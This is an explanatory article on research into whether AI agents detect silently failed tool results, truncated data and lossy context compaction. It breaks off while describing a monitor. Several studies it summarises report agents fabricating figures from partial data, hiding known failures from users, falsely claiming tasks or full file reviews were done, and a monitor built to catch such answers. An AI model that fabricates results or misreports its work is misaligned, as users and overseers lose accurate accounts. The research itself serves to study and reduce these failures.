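# Do AI agents notice when their tools, memory or context have silently failed?

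## How an agent gets its information, and what a silent failure is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, calls tools such as a file reader, a database or a web search, reads the results, and continues until it writes a final answer. Apart from its training, the agent has only these inputs to work from, and an input can be wrong without any error message. For example, a file reader may return half a file, a database may ignore one of the conditions in a query, or a summary of earlier work may leave out a figure the agent needs. Since about 2024, researchers have been deliberately breaking agents' inputs to see whether the agents notice, whether they tell the user, and what they do next.

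In the example below, a user asks an agent for a company's total revenue, and the sales are in a table with one row per sale.

### The loop, the context window and the memory store

The model at the centre of an agent only reads and writes text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model writes either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

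To answer the revenue question, the model requests the sales table, the harness opens the file and pastes the rows into the prompt, and the model adds them up or calls a calculator. The model receives only the pasted text, so if half the rows are missing from it, the model's input contains no record of those sales.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together, so the prompt cannot grow indefinitely. Tool results fill the window quickly. In a worked example in *Context engineering* (Isabella He, Anthropic, 2026), an agent read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The prompt reached 335,279 tokens, 96% of them from file contents, which is more than the 200,000-token limit of earlier models.

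Harnesses therefore remove text as they go. One way is to replace old payloads (the content that tools return) with a short placeholder, keeping only the record that each call took place. The other is compaction, which replaces a long conversation history with a shorter version, often a summary written by a model. In the Anthropic example, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced all the earlier history. It kept all three of the main facts checked and none of the three obscure figures from appendix tables. This was a single run, and the example was designed with an expectation of which facts would be lost, so it illustrates compaction but doesn't measure how much is usually lost. The same page calls compaction "lossy by design". After compaction, an agent that read the sales table an hour ago may be working from a single line about it.

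Many agents also have a memory store outside the window, made up of files or a database, where they write notes in one session and read them in another. Retrieval is the step that searches such a store, or any large collection of documents, and copies the matching passages into the prompt. An agent that noted the company's revenue in spring can retrieve the note in autumn, after the accounts have changed. Whichever route the information takes, it reaches the model as text in the prompt, and the model can't check it against the outside world without making another call.

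### Loud and silent failures

Many failures are loud, meaning that the agent receives a sign that something went wrong. *Errors*, a page in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), gives a typical example. An agent asks for a note called "drafts", which does not exist. The reply carries an error flag and a sentence explaining that there is no such note and that the only known one is "welcome". A model can read that and try again with the right name. Timeouts, "permission denied" messages and server error codes are also loud failures.

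For the silent kind, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, give a definition that is short enough to use exactly. Call the request *q*. A silent failure is a reply that carries a success status and whose content does not answer *q*. (An API, in the title, is the interface through which one program sends requests to another. On the web the usual success status is HTTP 200, which stands for "OK".)

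The definition works because a response's status is separate from its payload. The status shows that the server processed the request and sent something back, but not whether the payload is useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) defines *V_q(z)* as 1 if the payload *z* holds valid and usable data for the request *q*, and 0 if it does not. A silent failure is then a success status with *V_q(z)* = 0. The value depends on *q* because the same payload can be valid for one request and invalid for another. Half of a sales table is a good answer to "show me some sales", but a failure if the request was for all of them. In a test from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent needed the whole table but received a truncated read, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the full table summed to $48,750.

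Papers on this subject use different terms for roughly the same distinction. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, contrasts errors an agent can read with errors it must infer. Sethi and colleagues distinguish signalled from unsignalled failures. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduced the ToolMaze test suite, distinguishes explicit from implicit ones.

Applying the definition to summaries and memories means stretching it slightly, because a compacted history has no status field and just replaces the full history in the prompt. It makes sense to treat its arrival as the success status and *q* as whatever the agent now needs from it. A memory lookup fits more easily, because the lookup can succeed and return a note that is out of date.

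Silent failures also tend to last longer than loud ones. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that run language models for customers, points out that engineers fix loud failures because their monitoring catches them. A fault that drops turns from a conversation or substitutes a cheaper model sets off no alarm if every reply still carries HTTP 200, so it can remain indefinitely. The agent or the person reading its answer may be the only one left who can catch it.

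The definition excludes two related problems. The first is a wrong call by the agent, such as requesting last year's revenue when the user wanted this year's. In that case the reply answers *q* correctly. The second is prompt injection, a deliberate attack in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read and follow. A silent failure can happen without an attacker.

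### What could give a silent failure away

Silent failures differ greatly in how much evidence they leave for an agent to find. Some leave a visible defect in the payload, which the agent only has to read to find. Sethi and colleagues deliberately created several of these: a success status with no data, the word "[REDACTED]" or the string "#Zx!!" in place of an account balance, a record without the requested field, and a text that stops just before the value. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a software package with a component for handling replies marked "200 OK" whose body reads "Service under maintenance".

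Seeing the error text does not always help an agent notice a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which covers eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system, records a bug that saved an HTTP 400 error page into a cache. A language model later in the pipeline found the error text, without its error status, where it should have found industry news. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

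Other payloads look normal but conflict with something else the agent has read or learned. A revenue total might be lower than a single quarter's figure that the agent read earlier. A directory listing might give the sales table 400 rows when the payload has 200. A count of customers might be negative, which is impossible. To notice the problem, the agent has to compare the payload with a second piece of information, which must already be in the prompt or in what the model learned in training.

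Other failures give the agent no visible sign that anything went wrong. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in a commercial people-search service. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned zero, with HTTP 200 and no error, as if those companies had no vice presidents. When the researchers kept "vp" but wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of the comma the service expected, they got 160,884 results, the same number as with no size range, because the server had ignored the size condition. Li and colleagues blame the interface rather than the model, because the service's published description accepted any text in the seniority field. Dip and colleagues found at least one silent fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs, so the problem is not limited to this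 service.

An agent cannot catch a failure like this by reading more carefully. Suppose it queries a database for European revenue only and gets back $48,750. The database may have applied the filter and returned Europe's revenue, or ignored the filter and returned the worldwide total. If the agent has no other information that bears on the figure, its prompt is identical in both cases, so however long the model reasons, it has no basis for accepting the figure in one case and rejecting it in the other. It can treat all replies with more suspicion, but then it will doubt correct replies as much as wrong ones.

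The agent or the harness can check whether the database applied the Europe condition by also asking it for revenue outside Europe and revenue with no condition. The European and non-European figures should add up to the unconditional one, but if the database ignores conditions, all three will be $48,750 and the first two won't add up to the third. Dip and colleagues built an automatic test for counts on this identity, and Li and colleagues also compare calls with and without a condition instead of judging any single reply.

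Which category a failure falls into depends on the agent's situation as well as on the error. In the example of the $32,000 total, the defect would be visible if the truncated table had broken off in the middle of a row. If the table ended cleanly but the agent had already seen a row count, the count would conflict with the number of rows in the table. With neither sign, the table would look complete. A model that knows more, or an agent that has gathered more information, has more to check a result against.

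### Where the question came from: *Tools Fail*

Much of this goes back to *Tools Fail*, which Sun, Min and colleagues presented at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2024. Most work on tool use at the time treated choosing the right tool as the hard part, and error-recovery methods generally assumed that an error came with a message. Sun and colleagues traced bad tool outputs to faulty input from the model, missing context, or the tool itself. They observed that faults in the tool itself are mostly silent, so a model has to rely on indirect cues, such as two tools that disagree or an answer that changes between attempts.

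In their main experiment, they gave five models of the time a broken calculator. They generated 300 equations, each with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and put a false result into the prompt as the calculator's output. To make the result false, they changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. The models then had to give the answer. The table shows the percentage of equations each model got right, first on its own (the best of three prompts), then with a working calculator, then with the broken one under three prompts.

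| Model | No calculator | Working calculator | Broken calculator | Broken, with step-by-step reasoning | Broken, with reasoning and a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 46 | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 | 86 | 89 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 | 29 | 42 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 | 60 | 84 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 93 | 95 |

GPT-3.5 solved 85% of these equations by itself but only 23% when given a broken calculator. The models tended to copy the false number, sometimes with an invented justification. Adding a two-sentence disclaimer, with a warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and a request to verify the output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%. GPT-4 and Gemini had much less room to improve.

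In an easier version of the task, the researchers mixed the 300 false results with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each. Without any warning or request for reasoning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. So although GPT-3.5 usually passed false numbers on, it could often recognise one when asked. The larger models even caught most of the errors in equations they could not solve. With warnings, though, the smaller models began to reject correct results as well.

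A second test used ALFRED, a benchmark of household chores in simulated rooms. The robot relies on an object detector and on a planner that picks its next movement. If the detector labels a tomato as an apple, the mistake passes silently to the planner. Sun and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the camera image, the state of the task and one tool's output, and again asked them to accept or reject the output. They scored the answers by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On the planner's outputs, GPT-4o scored 43 and Gemini 49 with a plain prompt. With the disclaimer they scored 42 and 55, and with a checklist of common planner failures and step-by-step reasoning they scored 60 and 65. On the detector's outputs, scores stayed between 56 and 69 with every prompt, partly because the models rejected many outputs whose mistakes did not affect the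 task.

The models are long out of date, and it is easy to read too much into the calculator result. Most of those errors were conflicts in the sense above, because the models could do much of the arithmetic themselves, and the disclaimer prompted them to do so. Such a warning helps little when a model has little to check the result against. When Dip and colleagues gave seven newer models a checklist prompt based on the 2024 one, on API faults that left no trace in the reply, wrong answers fell only from 74.0% to 72.3%. Kraishan also found that a line asking the agent to check each result did not change how often it noticed a fault. A lack of anything to check against explains this finding less well, because some of the altered values in those tasks could have conflicted with things the agent had already seen.

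## Noticing a failure, reporting it and recovering from it

In the calculator test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 could often recognise a false result when asked, but usually copied it into its answer. Most tests of agents only record whether the agent completed the task, so they would not distinguish an agent that can't recognise an error from one that can but doesn't act on it.

### What a single success score mixes

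An agent that meets a failure can notice it, report it to the user, change course, and recover, meaning it still reaches the right result. Each can happen without the others. Suppose an agent needs the whole sales table, which totals $48,750, but receives only half of the rows.

- The agent notices and goes no further. It writes in its working notes that the directory listing gave 400 rows and the table has 200, then reports $32,000 without comment.
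- The agent tells the user without having noticed. It ends all its answers with a stock sentence about possibly incomplete data, and this wrong total gets the sentence too.
- The agent changes course without having noticed. Its next step happens to open the file with a different tool, which returns the same half, and it reports $32,000.
- The agent recovers by luck. The harness clears the first reply to save space, so the agent makes the same call again. This time the whole table arrives, and it reports $48,750.

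Under a success score, the lucky agent gets full marks and the other three get nothing. An agent also gets nothing if it spots the missing rows, tries two other tools and tells the user that it could find only half of the table. Kraishan points out that an agent that never saw a problem needs a different fix from one that saw it and could not get around it.

An agent can falsely report success and still receive full reward if it later completes the task. *EnvOpt* (2026), a paper on training environments for agents, describes two runs of a task in which the agent had to deliver audio clips. In both, the agent tried to put the clips in a download tray before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. In one run the agent apologised for the error, while in the other it wrote that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". The agent later obtained permission and delivered the clips to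 an approved place in both runs, and each run received full reward because the grading program checked only the final state.

### An experiment that measured the stages separately

Kraishan measured noticing, changing course and recovering separately in the same trials. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. Its simulated environments are small Python programs and include a file system, a trading account, travel booking and car controls. The experiment used 24 tasks, sampled at random from 312 suitable ones and balanced across these areas. In a typical task, the user makes five requests in sequence, and the agent works on each until it replies without calling a tool.

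A layer between the agent and its tools broke one call per trial, usually an early one. Three of the faults were loud:

- The call timed out.
- The tool had disappeared from the list of available tools.
- The tool rejected the call because of an unknown argument, as if somebody had renamed a parameter.

The fourth fault, silent corruption, let the call succeed but altered the reply. It changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The reply kept its type and shape, and the underlying environment stayed correct. A fifth set of trials had no fault.

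The six models came from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, with one model from each that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. None of them was among the strongest models when the paper appeared in October 2026. Each model attempted every task twice under each of the five conditions, for a total of 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials, in which the two Claude models had an extra line in their prompt, brought the total to 1,920. The analysis excludes 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool.

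To measure whether agents noticed faults, Kraishan showed a separate model one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and asked whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan did not tell this model whether there had been a fault. An agent counted as changing course if its first action after the fault used a different tool or different arguments from the failed call.

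The definition of recovery compares end states. Take every field in the environment after a reference run without a fault, such as the account balance or the list of files. The agreement *A* is the share of those fields that have the same value after the trial:

*A* = (fields with the same value in both runs) / (all fields in the reference run)

A trial counts as recovered only if *A* = 1, so a trial that matches nine fields out of ten has not recovered. The reference is a clean run by the same model on the same task, not the benchmark's official solution. A model that cannot do the task even without a fault therefore does not count as failing to recover. However, a trial can count as recovered with a wrong end state if the clean run ended there too.

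| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps compared with clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not defined | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

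Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the clean trials in which the call had succeeded. The silent figure is imprecise because there were only 24 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.7% to 71.2%. That is still well below the interval for loud faults, which starts at 88.3%.

The baseline for the recovery rates is the 63.3% in the first row, because agents vary from run to run even without a fault. It measures how often two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state. This rate was 84.4% for the non-reasoning Claude model and 41.7% for three of the others. A recovery rate of 60% after a timeout is therefore about what repeating the task without any fault would give. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%, and Kraishan notes that this is the one fault that retrying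 cannot fix.

The 60.4% recovery rate for silent corruption is less comforting, because recovery measures the state of the environment and not what the agent tells the user. If the user asks how much fuel is in the tank and the corrupted reply gives 30 litres instead of 40, the agent can report 30 and still leave every field of the simulated car correct. The trial then counts as recovered even though the user got a wrong answer.

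The measure of changing course has a similar weakness. After a silent fault, an agent that suspects nothing goes on to the next step of its task, which usually differs from the previous call and so counts as a change of course. The measure makes more sense for loud faults, where the obvious alternative is to send the same call again. Under every fault, agents made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of trials. The longer runs on a single tool in the table were mostly retries with different arguments.

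### The weak link between noticing and recovering

In the pooled trials, agents that noticed a fault recovered no more often than those that missed it. Recovery was 55.6% when the agent had treated the result as a problem and 55.7% when it had not.

That comparison pools very different faults, though, which hides any benefit that noticing may have. Agents noticed a missing tool 91% of the time but recovered from it only 40% of the time, because noticing that a tool is missing does not restore it. They noticed corruption only 59% of the time but reached the clean end state in 60% of trials, because a wrong value often doesn't affect what the agent writes to the environment.

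When Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed the fault had 1.51 times the odds of recovering, a statistically significant difference. Holding the model fixed as well reduced the odds ratio to 1.29, which could be due to chance, so some of the link seems to come from certain models being better at both noticing and recovering. The reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed course more often, but they did not recover more often.

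Noticing a failure can still be useful. The main benefit of catching a wrong value is a better answer to the user, and this measure of recovery does not cover answer quality.

### Error messages and content

Kraishan concludes that agents respond to error messages and not to the content a tool returns. The main evidence is that agents noticed the three loud faults at almost exactly the same rate. These faults all produce an error message but need different responses: a timeout calls for a retry, a missing tool for a new plan and a renamed parameter for a reworded call. Agents noticed corruption 33 points less often than timeouts, although both occurred at the same median step.

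The explanation is plausible, because an agent can read an error message without knowing anything about the task. To detect a corrupted value, the agent has to compare it with other information. For example, it might notice that the fuel level exceeds the size of the tank, that a list has lost an item it had a moment ago, or that a stock symbol belongs to a different company from the one the user asked about.

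Taken literally, though, "not the content" is too strong. Agents reported a problem more than twice as often after a corrupted reply as after a correct one, and they could only have distinguished the two by their content. Agents evidently check content some of the time, but much less reliably than they read error messages.

It is also unclear how many of the missed corruptions an agent could have caught. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of what fault-injection tests can prove, observes that later tool calls may contradict the injected error, may contradict it only after it has influenced the agent's work, or may never contradict it. An agent that looks up a share price for the first time and gets a figure 25% too high may have nothing to compare it with. The 41% of corruptions that agents missed can include such cases as well as plain oversights.

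The measure also depends on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed something odd but didn't mention it counts as not having noticed. The true rate of noticing may therefore be higher than 58.8%.

### False alarms

The 26.8% rate on correct results matters because most tool results are correct. Kraishan does not calculate what this means for somebody who relies on an agent's warnings, but the published rates allow a rough estimate. If 2% of calls failed silently (an invented figure) and none failed loudly, the agent would respond to 10,000 calls as follows.

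| | Agent reports a problem | Agent reports no problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | 118 | 82 | 200 |
| Correct result | 2,626 | 7,174 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,744 | 7,256 | 10,000 |

Only 118 of the 2,744 alarms would be true, or about 4%. A user who investigated every alarm would check 22 correct results for each real failure, and would still miss 82 failures. An alarm is a weak signal for a person to act on. It raises the chance that a result is wrong from 2% to 4.3%, and the absence of one lowers it to 1.1%.

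The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. If 20% of calls failed silently, 35% of the alarms would be true. If only 2% did, the agent would have to raise false alarms on just 1.2% of correct results, down from 26.8%, for half of its alarms to be true.

The calculation may be too pessimistic. The 26.8% false-alarm rate comes from one call near the middle of each clean trial and may not hold for every call. It also counts any remark that treats a result as a problem, including remarks that fall short of warning the user. Still, a noticing rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an agent that complained about every result would notice 100% of failures.

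### Knowing about a failure and not telling

Agents sometimes know about a failure and leave it out of their answer. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. In the simplest version, the agent had to answer a question from a file it could not open. The broken tools returned error messages, so the failure was visible. On average, the models still answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

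The logs show that the agents had often noticed the failure. In one case the agent searched for a drug's dose, its log recorded "Dose found: None", and it then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When the task was to download and analyse a document that did not exist, the models wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never did so in that task, because it consistently labelled its made-up files as synthetic.

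Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but their definition does not require intent. It covers any case where the final report makes the task look successful although, according to the record of the run, it failed. The answer format may be part of the cause, because many of the tasks required a fixed format, such as a single choice from a list, which leaves little room for an explanation. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

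Agents also sometimes report a failure that they could have worked around. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, when the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in what they class as honest failure, which includes runs with no answer. Only 6.6% reached the correct answer, although every task had another route to it.

### False success

Some false reports are about an action rather than a piece of information. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent says it has done something but the state of the environment shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. This can happen even when no tool has failed. For the customer, the agent's message is then the silent failure, because it looks like a success but is false.

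Advani analysed 9,876 recorded conversations from τ²-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks the end state. The agents, from eight model families, failed in 1,730 conversations. Advani sorted these failures by searching for phrases in the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success. Phrases such as "I cannot" counted as an honest failure, as did handing the customer over to a human. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

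| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failures. False success occurred in roughly 10% of all conversations in airline and retail and 0.4% in telecom. Its share of failures varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

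The most likely reason for the low telecom figure is that the customer can check whether a fix worked. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the simulated telecom customer 30 tools for operating and inspecting a mock phone, such as ones that check the status bar or switch off airplane mode. They call this dual control, because both sides can act on the environment. If the agent says that mobile data works again, the customer can check and reply that it doesn't. The airline and retail customers have no tools, so they can't check what the agent tells them.

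Advani presents this as an observation, not a proven cause, because there is only one dual-control domain, with 15 false successes in it. The text search could also undercount false successes in telecom, since it looks for phrases about refunds, bookings and orders and would miss a false "your internet is working". But undercounting cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the rate would be 21%, less than half the airline rate.

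A more serious difference is in the grading. A telecom task passes if the phone ends up working, regardless of how. In the other domains the database has to match an expected result, so an agent can truthfully describe what it did and still fail. In one airline task, the rules forbade changes to a basic-economy flight but allowed a change of cabin, so Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in the sample, upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flight. The expected result was a refusal, so a truthful closing message in a case like this would count as a false success. Such cases are probably a minority, because a person who read 100 of the conversations labelled false success agreed with 92 of the labels.

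A second dataset avoids the need to interpret agents' wording. In AppWorld, a test with simulated email, shopping and payment apps, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani found that agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record. The models were older, and the figure leaves out two of the four agent designs because they never recorded "fail".

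Agents also often claim success when they have evidence that they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of robot control, Anthropic's Claude Code claimed that the task was complete at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The last camera images the agents had received were enough to show that most of these claims were false, but the agents usually made them without looking again. Telling the agents which actions had failed lowered the rate of false claims only from 87.5% to 81.2%. A robot can carry out every movement without an error and still leave a cup in the wrong place. Rates vary widely between tests. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which requires the agent to state whether it succeeded when it ends a robot task, three agents made false claims in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts.

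An agent that makes a false claim may well believe it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the user's request concerned, and reported "Done". The agent had done the work and probably hadn't noticed the mistake, so a rule against lying would not have prevented the false report.

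*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's report with the record of its actions instead of the end state. The researchers asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. Nothing was broken, and all the files fit in the context window. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file completely unread. In those runs, it claimed a full review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time and admitted it only 19.6% of the time. The tasks were designed to be demanding, so these rates will not hold for all work.

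The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users knew that somebody still had to read the remaining files.

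## Tool results that are incomplete or unusable

The agents in the file-review test skipped files they could have read. An agent that reads everything it receives can also miss data if the tool returns only part of it.

Incomplete results are common in ordinary software. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 tools from a scientific collection called ToolUniverse and found 38 cases of missing data or fields, the most common problem. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a document archive whose date search fetched at most 20 results. The code that turned the results into text for the agent counted only the fetched results, so for the year 1920 the agent read "Found 20 document(s)" although the archive held 4,772 matches.

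Other tools mark where they cut a result. *TurnCost* (2026) found such markers in only 0.92% of the tool results in a set of coding-agent runs, but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one. Agents don't necessarily fetch the rest. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. When a result was too long, the software returned the first part, and the agents never requested the second. This did not hold in two other sets of logs, and the count would miss an agent that ran a narrower search instead of requesting the second part. The first part may be enough to find one file, but an agent adding up a column needs the whole result.

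### Nine faults and four agents

Kaynar and colleagues compared partial data with other kinds of failure. They tested agents in RetryRealistic, an isolated environment with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The agents had eight tools and 30 tasks, which required a minimum of two to seven tool calls each, depending on the task. In each faulted run, the researchers made one chosen call fail. Some faults were temporary, and retrying worked half the time. The others were permanent, so the agent had to get the data another way.

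Each agent attempted each task three times under every applicable fault, a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the final answers with the known correct ones. A wrong or unsupported value counted as fabricated. A run counted as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent's model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
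| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but fabricated more than three times as often. The next table shows the results for each fault, pooled across the four agents.

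| Fault | Effect of a retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, marked successful | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
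| Login required | Fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script ends with an error code | Fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or record not found | Fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to more than twice as much fabrication as any other fault, and it was the worst fault for every agent. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. The true effect is probably larger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it had nothing to remove or alter, for example because the query returned a single row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

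However, any wrong value counts as "fabricated", so the category includes ordinary mistakes. Kaynar and colleagues also conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their data support this, but the difference is modest. The type of fault accounted for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so most of the variation came from neither.

Two other benchmarks had similar results, although they measure task success rather than honesty. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) altered four stages of a tool call for seven models, and changes to the returned content reduced success the most. In the ToolMaze tests from *When Tools Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there was no fault, 49% after a temporary error message, and under 6% after a temporary wrong value.

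### How half a table became a total

The $32,000 revenue figure came from the partial-data fault, in which the tool returned half of the rows but reported success. The rows were genuine and the agent added them correctly, but it wrongly described the sum as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750.

The missing half of the rows contained $16,750, about a third of the revenue, so even an agent that knew half the rows were missing could not have estimated the total by doubling, which gives $64,000. It had to suspect that rows were missing and then fetch them another way. It could check by using a shell command to count the lines in a file or a query to count the rows in a database.

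### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behaviour silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives it, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on that data. Another possible explanation is that agents fabricate answers after repeating a failing call and running short of steps. To test this, the researchers counted how often the agents repeated a visibly failed call when the fault was permanent.

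| Repeats of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |

If agents fabricated because they were struggling, fabrication should have been most common in runs with three or more repeats, but it was least common there. Part of this pattern, though, comes from how the researchers counted. A truncated table never fails visibly, so runs with truncated data fall into the group with 0 or 1 repeats and raise its fabrication rate. When a tool refused access, which an agent can hardly miss, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

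The researchers therefore counted repeated calls separately for runs with partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs (91%), the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is consistent with silent ingestion but doesn't prove it, because repeating the call would have returned the same faulty data. An agent that had noticed the problem might sensibly have tried a different tool.

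The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed only what the failed tool call returned. On 27 tasks, the researchers broke the same call at the same point and returned a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable.

| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
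| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The share of runs in which agents admitted failure hardly varied. Agents given partial data fabricated answers 19 percentage points more often than agents given a denial, and answered correctly 18.5 points less often. So if the tool had clearly refused, many of the agents that fabricated would have found another route to the right answer rather than admitted failure. With 324 runs for each payload, the gap between an empty result and a denial is small enough to be chance.

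The effect also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, as silent ingestion would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 37% and 33%, so most of its wrong answers must have had another cause. Removing the agents' written reasoning increased fabrication, and telling them to be honest did not reduce it when data was partial.

### A monitor that checks answers against tool outputs

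Kaynar and colleagues then tried to catch fabricated answers before they reached the user. In an early version, a second language model judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Advani had similar trouble using language models to detect false claims of success in customer-service conversations. None of Advani's setups scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

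The final version leaves most of the checking to ordinary code. While the agent works, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) watches for patterns such as repeated failing calls and can send the agent advice, but it starts only after an error has appeared. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor proceeds as follows:

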